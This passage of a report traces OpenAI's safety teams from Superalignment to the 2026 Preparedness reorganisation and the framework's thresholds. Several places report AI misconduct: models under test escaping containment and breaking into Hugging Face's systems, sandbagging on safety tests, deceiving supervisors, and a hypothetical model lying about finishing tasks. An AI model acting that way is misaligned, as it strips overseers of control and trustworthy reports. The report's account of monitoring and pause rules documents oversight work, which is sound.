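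News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago". Kahn gives a different order of events, in which Leike resigned and the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

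Both accounts could be true if managers had started moving work to other teams before telling everyone the team was ending. OpenAI would then have a point, because the dissolution would not have been a hurried reaction to two resignations. But the company gave no details of what had changed in those weeks, and starting early would not make the change uncontroversial. It might even have contributed to Leike's departure, though he did not mention it in the posts the press quoted.

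Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day, Brockman posted a longer answer signed by both men. They wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and needed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. That slightly oversimplifies the change, because the team's main paper was a series of experiments on existing models. The bigger difference is that testing a new model shows whether it is dangerous now, while the Superalignment team wanted to know whether people could still supervise models that did not exist yet.

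There is also a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a column for the technology site The Information, Holmes contrasted the new arrangement with keeping the researchers "cloistered", but he thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

### Did the team get its computing power?

Kahn published his investigation four days after Leike's posts. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president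 of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, and another said it had existed from the start. These accounts are mostly compatible, but the timing matters for explaining why the team failed. The shortage looks like a consequence of Sutskever's loss of power if it began in November 2023, but if it began in July, OpenAI was already neglecting its promise while he was still chief scientist and a board member.

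The sources were all anonymous. They told Fortune that they feared for their jobs or for equity they had already earned, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened to take that equity from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But Leike and William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made similar complaints under their own names. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

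Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker spoke to more than 100 people for an April 2026 profile of Altman, according to Mother Jones (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary of the profile, the team actually received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. The summary does not make clear whether this is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger supply it had later. Either way, the figure is far below the promised 20% and is consistent with what Fortune's sources said two years earlier.

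OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment in May 2024. A group of US senators later asked the company, in a letter on the website of Senator Schatz's office, what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman wrote on X the next day that the commitment was for safety efforts across the entire company, NDTV (2024) reported.

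On this reading, OpenAI could refuse the Superalignment team's requests and still keep its promise, as long as it spent enough on safety elsewhere. The 2023 launch announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the 20% to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts can count toward the 20%, the pledge is much easier to meet than the one OpenAI published. The senators made it easier for OpenAI to count them by asking about AI safety in general.

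OpenAI's best defence is that the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement set no amount for the first year. A share of 1% or 2% would fit a reading in which most of the computing power arrives at the end, so the reports do not strictly prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. But a company that planned to deliver later could have told the team so, and Kahn's source said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI then dissolved the team with more than three years left.

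It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI singled the team out, because researchers at AI companies nearly always want more chips than they can get, and Kahn gives no figures for how often other teams' requests failed. But the team was unusual in having a public promise, and its leaders had presumably planned their research around it. Kahn's source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The shortage was a basic problem for a plan that relied on running automated researchers at a huge scale.

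### Who left and who carried on

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report carried by TechYes. Schulman had supported Altman during the board crisis, so he was probably on better terms with the leadership than Sutskever had been. By late August 2024 he had left too, and any successor would be at least the third person in charge of the work that year.

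His exit was one of many that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within a few months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kokotajlo's estimate covers people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, whether or not they belonged to the Superalignment team. It excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products, so it does not mean that OpenAI had lost half of all its safety staff. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI who no longer worked there, but he had joined in 2022 and still had friends at the company, so he was in a position to make a decent estimate. The figure depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, and neither he nor OpenAI published a list.

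The publicly known departures support him to some extent. At least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left by the end of August: Sutskever, Leike, Burns, Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. That is a large loss for a research project less than nine months after its first publication, even if some turnover is normal at a company where researchers can easily find other jobs.

Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI became more focused on products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also told Goldman that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. If he was right, moving the remaining researchers to other teams would not have fixed this, because they would still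 have needed the same permission to publish. In the statement Fortune printed, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the numbers, and said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Some of the work continued. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI had also set up a Safety and Security Committee in May, which advised on critical decisions but did not replace the research. The Alignment research team was hiring by September 2024, so if OpenAI was ever without a group assigned to alignment, the gap lasted no more than four months. OpenAI has not said how many of the 25 people it reassigned in May joined that team, or how much computing power the team received.

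## Why was the AGI Readiness team dissolved in October 2024?

OpenAI gave no public reason for dissolving its AGI Readiness team. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was resigning and that OpenAI would divide the team among other teams. His announcement, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, explains his own decision at length but has only two sentences on the end of the team, both about where its people and projects would go. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already started assigning parts of the team's subject area to other senior people and then decided not to replace Brundage, but the company has not confirmed this.

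### What the team advised on

NBC DFW reported in *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* that the team advised OpenAI on whether the company could handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage it. Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board. He thought the world's readiness depended partly on governments regulating AI companies, so his work included how outsiders should constrain OpenAI.

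He had joined OpenAI more than six years earlier as a research scientist on its policy team, and later became Head of Policy Research. He credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them. Much of that work probably came before AGI Readiness had its name, but it affected OpenAI's releases more directly than any Mission Alignment work known to outsiders.

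In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, former member Steven Adler describes how the team began. OpenAI's governance team had worked on regulation of frontier AI, tests for dangerous abilities, and controls on computing hardware. Once policymakers were paying attention to these subjects, the group looked for questions further ahead. Under Brundage, it settled on what it would take for AGI to benefit everyone if OpenAI or anyone else built it. Outsiders could easily confuse AGI Readiness with Preparedness, which tested models. Adler's interviewer, who follows OpenAI closely, did so, and Adler corrected him.

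Adler's main project there was about personhood credentials, which would let people prove that they are real without revealing who they are. As AI agents become able to do more of what people do online, websites will find it harder to tell whether a visitor is human. Requiring everyone to show identification would end anonymity. Many passports, however, contain a chip with data cryptographically signed by the government. A zero-knowledge proof could use that data to show that a visitor holds a valid US passport without revealing whose it is.

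Such a system would have drawbacks. If only one organisation issued credentials, everyone would have to trust it. If five did, one person could collect five credentials and use them to run five bot accounts. Adler thought the second problem was worth accepting.

The team was also working on a framework of "levels" of AI, because Brundage thought the term AGI suggested a single threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credits the team with developing OpenAI's five stages of AI progress, but Brundage claimed slightly less. He wrote that his team had lately been "fleshing out" the framework and that he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI.

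OpenAI's own readiness was hard to judge even from inside the company. Adler recalled that, while he worked on AGI readiness, it was sometimes hard to tell which models were coming, when, and what they would be able to do. A team without that information can give only general advice on whether the company is ready. Adler said OpenAI first restricted information very broadly and later made the restrictions more precise. Brundage, who dealt with the executives and the board, may have known more than his staff.

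### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which was the most important:

- **Opportunity cost and publishing.** He had no time for some research that he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and so many people examined what it published, that he could not easily publish on every subject he cared about.
- **Bias.** He found it difficult to be impartial about a company he worked for, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. When people in industry warn that AI is advancing quickly, he wrote, others often dismiss it as hype.
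- **Work accomplished.** He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do. He thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

Brundage's complaint about publishing was milder than some coverage suggested. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in research. Brundage wrote that he had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on reviewing publications, but that some limits were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. Still, he said the constraints had "become too much". This could mean that OpenAI tightened its rules, or that Brundage wanted to write things that the old rules already made difficult.

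The third reason is also ambiguous, because Brundage did not say whether OpenAI had acted on his advice. If it had, he would normally have had more to do, since new models keep raising new questions. He may have concluded that further advice from inside the company would change little.

Meyer suggests that Brundage had another motive for leaving. Brundage had once worked on methods for safety testing and on national and international AI governance, but by 2024 his job covered only preparation for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior policy staff such as Anna Makanju, a former White House official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. It had also just moved the team's economists under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer speculates that losing them finally led Brundage to leave.

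Meyer's theory is plausible, and it fits Brundage's remark that the economists had belonged to his team "until recently". But there is no direct evidence for it. Brundage did not mention this reason, and he did not respond to Meyer's request for comment. In his farewell post, he described advising OpenAI on AGI readiness as essentially his dream job and thanked his managers for trusting him with increasing responsibility. That does not rule out the theory, since people tend to be polite in farewell posts.

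### "Ready" and "on track"

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially.

He immediately qualified this, saying that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find the statement controversial, and that whether a company is ready now is a different question from whether it is on track to be ready in time.

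Brundage gave no firm answer on whether OpenAI was on schedule. He thought that would depend on how its safety and security culture developed, what incentives regulation created, and how difficult AI safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

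Brundage thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, for comments on drafts of the post. He is more likely to have been right about the leadership's view because they could have objected, but they could also have influenced his assessment of OpenAI. He had told the executives and the board what the gaps were, but he did not list them in the post, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has closed them since.

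Much of the coverage, including NBC DFW, The Decoder and heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*, quoted the verdict without its qualifications, though Meyer included the one about OpenAI's leadership. Quoted alone, the sentence reads like an accusation that OpenAI was hiding a failure, but the qualifications make it closer to a warning about the whole industry, which OpenAI's leaders may well have agreed with.

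### Who inherited the work?

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry and was "deeply grateful for his contributions", NBC DFW reported. The spokesperson expected him to have an impact "on a wider scale". OpenAI did not explain why it broke up the team instead of looking for a successor, as companies usually do when a manager resigns. It also did not name anyone who would now advise the board on readiness.

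The economists had the clearest reassignment. Brundage wrote that the Economic Research team, which Pamela Mishkin had led within AGI Readiness, would move under Chatterji. The team still exists, and OpenAI writes on its *Research and analysis* page that it periodically publishes work on how people use AI and its economic effects.

Disputes over what the economists could publish continued after the move. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED investigation, Cunningham told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on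 the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this.

Cunningham alleged pressure in a particular direction, which is more serious than Brundage's objection to the general burden of publishing from inside a prominent company. Cunningham's complaint came almost a year after the reorganization, so it does not show why OpenAI moved the economists, but it does suggest that giving their work a new owner was not enough to protect its independence.

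Chatterji was still chief economist in mid-2026, when he told central bankers at a forum in Sintra, Portugal, that AI would not make human workers redundant. 杨 reports in *AI会带来失业？* that he cited software development, where many people had expected jobs to fall but they had not. His message is convenient for OpenAI, but that does not prove bias. 杨 notes that researchers at the European Central Bank had not seen signs of mass layoffs caused by AI either.

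Brundage wrote that the rest of the team would move to other teams, which he did not name. At least two people who had worked with him on AGI readiness, Adler and Rosie Campbell, had left OpenAI by the end of 2024. Campbell had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on whether AI systems might have feelings. She told colleagues that, after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she saw no place at OpenAI to continue this kind of work. Her account is the best available evidence that the dissolution ended some of the team's work, though it covers only her own.

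Mission Alignment took over part of the AGI Readiness team's work. Altman had appointed Achiam to lead Mission Alignment four weeks before Brundage's announcement, and Brundage wrote that he was "working closely" with Achiam to transfer some projects to "the Mission Alignment team he is building", which suggests that Achiam was still assembling the team in late October. Neither Brundage nor Achiam has said publicly which projects moved. Achiam's interest in risks that existing safety frameworks might miss is consistent with his having inherited readiness work, but he could have developed it independently. OpenAI did not mention advice on readiness as part of his work in the biography it published in 2026.

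OpenAI moved at least some of the readiness projects into a team that it broke up about sixteen months later. Any projects still running then needed a new team for the second time, and OpenAI has not said whether they got one.

### How the ending compared with Superalignment's

| | Superalignment, May 2024 | AGI Readiness, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who left first? | Both leaders announced their departures before the news of the dissolution came out | Brundage announced his departure and the dissolution together |
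| Did the leader accuse the company? | Leike did; Sutskever did not | No |
| Did the work have a named new owner? | John Schulman was to take over Leike's responsibilities | Chatterji for the economic research and Achiam for some projects; nobody for the rest |

The order of the announcements does not show which decision came first. OpenAI may have decided to break up AGI Readiness because Brundage was leaving, or Brundage may have left because he knew the team was ending.

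Brundage differed in making no accusation, although some coverage obscured this. The Decoder wrote that he had serious concerns about the closure of his team, and heise online wrote that he opposed OpenAI's efforts to become more profit-oriented, but he wrote neither. He did write that AI companies and governments would not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves. He argued that a company pays for its own safety work, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Companies also cannot easily verify how careful their competitors are, so each may assume that the others are cutting corners and do the same. He added that this was not specifically about OpenAI.

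Brundage had some reasons to be tactful. He wanted people who cared about safety to keep working at OpenAI, and recommended it as a place where they could have a large impact. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding, model credits, and early access to new models, and would have no right to review his publications. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or make others doubt it. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*. In his resignation post, he had already raised the problem of how companies could prove that their AI is safe without giving away their secrets.

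Most of the people named to take over the team's work did not keep it for long. Schulman soon left OpenAI, and Achiam later lost his team. Only Chatterji is known to have kept what he inherited. Brundage had advised the board, and the closest later match for that work is Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team, which did not start until July 2026.

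## What happened to the Preparedness team and Safety Systems?

Preparedness tested new models for dangerous abilities, and Safety Systems protected the models that people used. Both were more directly involved in OpenAI's releases than the three teams the company had dissolved by February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, and the head of Safety Systems left. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it.

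### How the Preparedness Framework works

The version of the Preparedness Framework in force is the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company published on 15 April of that year. It covers only severe harm, and OpenAI now puts a number on the human cost: thousands of people killed or gravely injured. The economic limit is the same as in 2023. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and has set two thresholds for each:

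| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
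| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no real precedent. For self-improvement, OpenAI also gives a measurable sign of Critical ability, which is that AI produces an improvement as large as the step from the company's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

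The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, using the best tools available. The aim is to find out how much a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.
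3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and, where necessary, the board can reverse the decision.

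OpenAI can release a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, because someone could steal it or it could do harm from inside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

This is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI decides for itself what would meet a Critical standard. It can end a halt by writing a standard and concluding that it has met it. The advisory group cannot prevent this, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without them. OpenAI wrote that the group has no power to "filibuster".

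OpenAI also didn't assign the Preparedness team any task by name in the 2025 version. It assigned duties to the advisory group, the head of the safety organisation, the company's leadership and the board. So on paper, the procedure could continue without a team called Preparedness, and Preparedness staff could not have stopped a release on their own.

### What the 2025 revision changed

In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium risk grades from its 2023 Preparedness Framework, saying they had played no practical part in the work. It also dropped the second grading of models, which it had done after adding safeguards.

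The end of the second grading probably matters more. Suppose a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Under the old procedure, OpenAI could train the model to refuse, repeat the test and lower the grade if it refused. But a model that refuses the testers' questions might still help someone who spends weeks looking for a way around its training. OpenAI called the old method a "flawed approach", probably for this reason. Under the new procedure, the model keeps its High grade whatever safeguards OpenAI adds, and staff judge those separately, for example by asking experts to defeat them.

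OpenAI also changed the list of dangers. It removed persuasion, which it thought mostly needed solutions at the level of society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The company's own example from 2023, a persuasive model that safeguards bring down from high to medium, would no longer fall under the framework at all. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a second list, of subjects that it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical thresholds. That list also includes:

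- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- "sandbagging", when a model performs differently on safety tests than it does in real use
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that supervise the model.

A new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The argument for the clause is that one company's caution prevents little harm if an equally dangerous model is already available. It can also be argued that the clause gives every company a reason to wait for the least careful one to act first, though OpenAI's conditions limit this.

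OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, says the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and deals much better with the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. But it does not consider the framework "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticizes the removal of the lower grades, which had made it possible to place models on a scale from no danger to a level where training should stop, and to discuss how dangerous a model graded medium was.

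Steven Adler, the former AGI Readiness researcher, said he was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Such training can bring out abilities that the ordinary model does not show. In the 2025 version, OpenAI makes this testing depend on the access users will have, and mentions it for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) the company plans to publish.

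OpenAI also decides which models the procedure covers. The day before it published the revision, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That may have been fair, but outsiders had no test results to check it against.

### Who led Preparedness?

Preparedness had three heads in less than three years, and for about ten months it apparently had none.

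OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the first head of the Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. It did not announce the change, which came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The remark may be unfair to Madry's colleagues, but it is plausible because both leaders of Superalignment had left two months before his move.

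Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Madry, and Tejal Patwardhan began to manage the team's daily work. Candela stepped down around late March 2025 and made it public about three weeks later, writing on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. He made no complaint about safety, and OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework.

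OpenAI divided Candela's duties among several groups. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" of the risks under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had already chaired the group for two months and was responsible for deciding which safeguards a model needed. Several teams shared the rest of the work, such as measuring models' abilities and designing safeguards.

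This was sixteen months before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided Preparedness work among existing teams. If dividing the work counts as disbanding the team, OpenAI had arguably done that by April 2025 and then partly reversed it by hiring a new head.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, was changing too. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Altman, Madry, John Schulman, Lilian Weng of Safety Systems, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company they could "never really tell what we had promised", and Adler remembered something similar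 from his time on AGI Readiness.

In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. It had just closed Mission Alignment, another safety-oriented team, whose breakup became public the same month. Altman wrote on X that the new head would "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, as Engadget reporter Chen later recalled.

That same month, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, and safety experts said the company had not put in place the protections against misalignment that this rating requires. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that this model had not shown it. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*.

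The framework's wording favours the critics, though not decisively. In its list of safeguards for a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. The phrase about long-range autonomy comes from the neighbouring description of the risk. Arguably, a safeguard applies only where the risk exists. But the framework sets no High or Critical thresholds for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI had a lot of freedom to decide whether the model had it.

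### The July 2026 merger of safety and research

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led Safety Systems since 2024. According to TNW, he worked on alignment, training models with written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. These tests were also the main focus of Preparedness, so the two teams were doing overlapping work well before the merger.

In July 2026, Heidecke told staff in a memo that he was leaving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent head. Wired first reported these changes. The published accounts do not give Heidecke's reason for leaving, so it is unclear whether he objected to the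 merger, lost his place because of it, or had already decided to go. Achiam announced his own departure the same month.

Mark Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI needed to integrate safety work with the development of its most advanced models. He wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

This makes some sense. Staff who discover during training that a model lies about whether it has finished a task can change what the training rewards, but a week before launch they may only be able to add a filter or ask for a delay. That doesn't show that Heidecke's teams had been coming in too late, and Mark Chen gave no example in the remarks the press quoted.

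The merger also changed who settles disagreements. A research group that wants to continue a training run and a safety group that wants to stop it may now both answer to Glaese. She can decide quickly, but the disagreement is less likely to reach anyone outside her organisation.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team days after the disclosure.

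The Financial Times report appeared in mid-August, and most of what other outlets wrote about the breakup relies on it. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covered it on 17 August. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays the same report in more detail, so these articles don't independently confirm one another. CTech also describes Mission Alignment as a predecessor of Preparedness, although Preparedness is almost a year older.

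According to the report, OpenAI gave responsibility for the different risks to senior staff in existing teams. TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI, but after about five months as head of Preparedness he moved to work on the consequences of AI that can improve itself.

In a reply on 18 August, OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

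OpenAI therefore accepts that it has divided responsibility for the risks among several leaders. Brockman defended the restructuring, saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team.

The evidence suggests that Preparedness no longer exists in its earlier form, as one team with its own head. Its head has moved to a narrower subject, and OpenAI's spokesperson could have named a successor but instead listed three leaders who report to someone else. OpenAI may still use the name for the people under those leaders, which would make its denial literally true. The name of a current head or a list of the team's staff would mostly settle the question, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either.

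The division at least follows the framework, since the three leaders' subjects are the three abilities that OpenAI tracks. It fits the second list less well. A model that sandbags could distort the results of both biological and cybersecurity tests, so sandbagging does not belong to any one leader. OpenAI has not explained who is responsible for such problems. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group both have a view across all the subjects, but Jain also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and the group's members have other jobs.

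TNW went further, writing that under the old structure a named team had owned the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. Under the framework in place since 2025, however, the Safety Advisory Group made that decision and OpenAI's leadership decided what to do about it. The advantage of a single team was that the same people had run all the tests and could compare the results, so they would have been well placed to object if the advisory group misread them.

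One source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among some employees that the company was not focused enough, according to CTech's account of the Financial Times report. Staff were also tired of repeated reorganizations, so the remark may not have been about Preparedness in particular.

### The first Critical model

Within days of the reported breakup, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

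On 18 August, the same day as the denial, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also built a new monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

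Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It restricted access to the most powerful cybersecurity functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

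TNW noted that OpenAI's restraint came in August, after the team most associated with restraint had gone in July. But OpenAI had already paused some research use of its most advanced models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The August decisions show that OpenAI could still identify a dangerous model and slow down, even when that required considerable sacrifice. They are weaker evidence about the new structure, because staff who had worked on Preparedness a few weeks earlier probably ran many of the tests.

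It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Some experts thought it had acted too late. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan in July that on "a plain reading" the models in the Hugging Face incident had already crossed the Critical threshold. Johnson admitted that the wording left room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the incident may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It later said that Astra had not been involved in the incident and was the first model it had designated as Critical.

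OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter rules. This is compatible with the framework if those rules were the Critical standard that OpenAI had to specify before continuing, and the company evidently thought its safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and its post announcing that Astra had reached Critical still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI was therefore working out the rules for its first Critical model while preparing to release it.

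### The position in late 2026

In May 2026, when it published a document on its legal duties, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a third version by early December.

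The posts since August give some idea of what the new version may look like. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue any reinforcement learning run. It wants to work towards "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence, like those that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, it divided its precautions among three stages:

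- during research, it keeps models in isolated environments
- when its own staff use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely
- when it releases a model to the public, it adds protections against misuse.

This moves much of the checking earlier than in the 2025 version, which does most of it shortly before release. Mark Chen had wanted this from the merger in July. People who work on training every day may be better placed to do such checks than a separate team that receives a nearly finished model. OpenAI has also given some outside organisations access to assess its safeguards.

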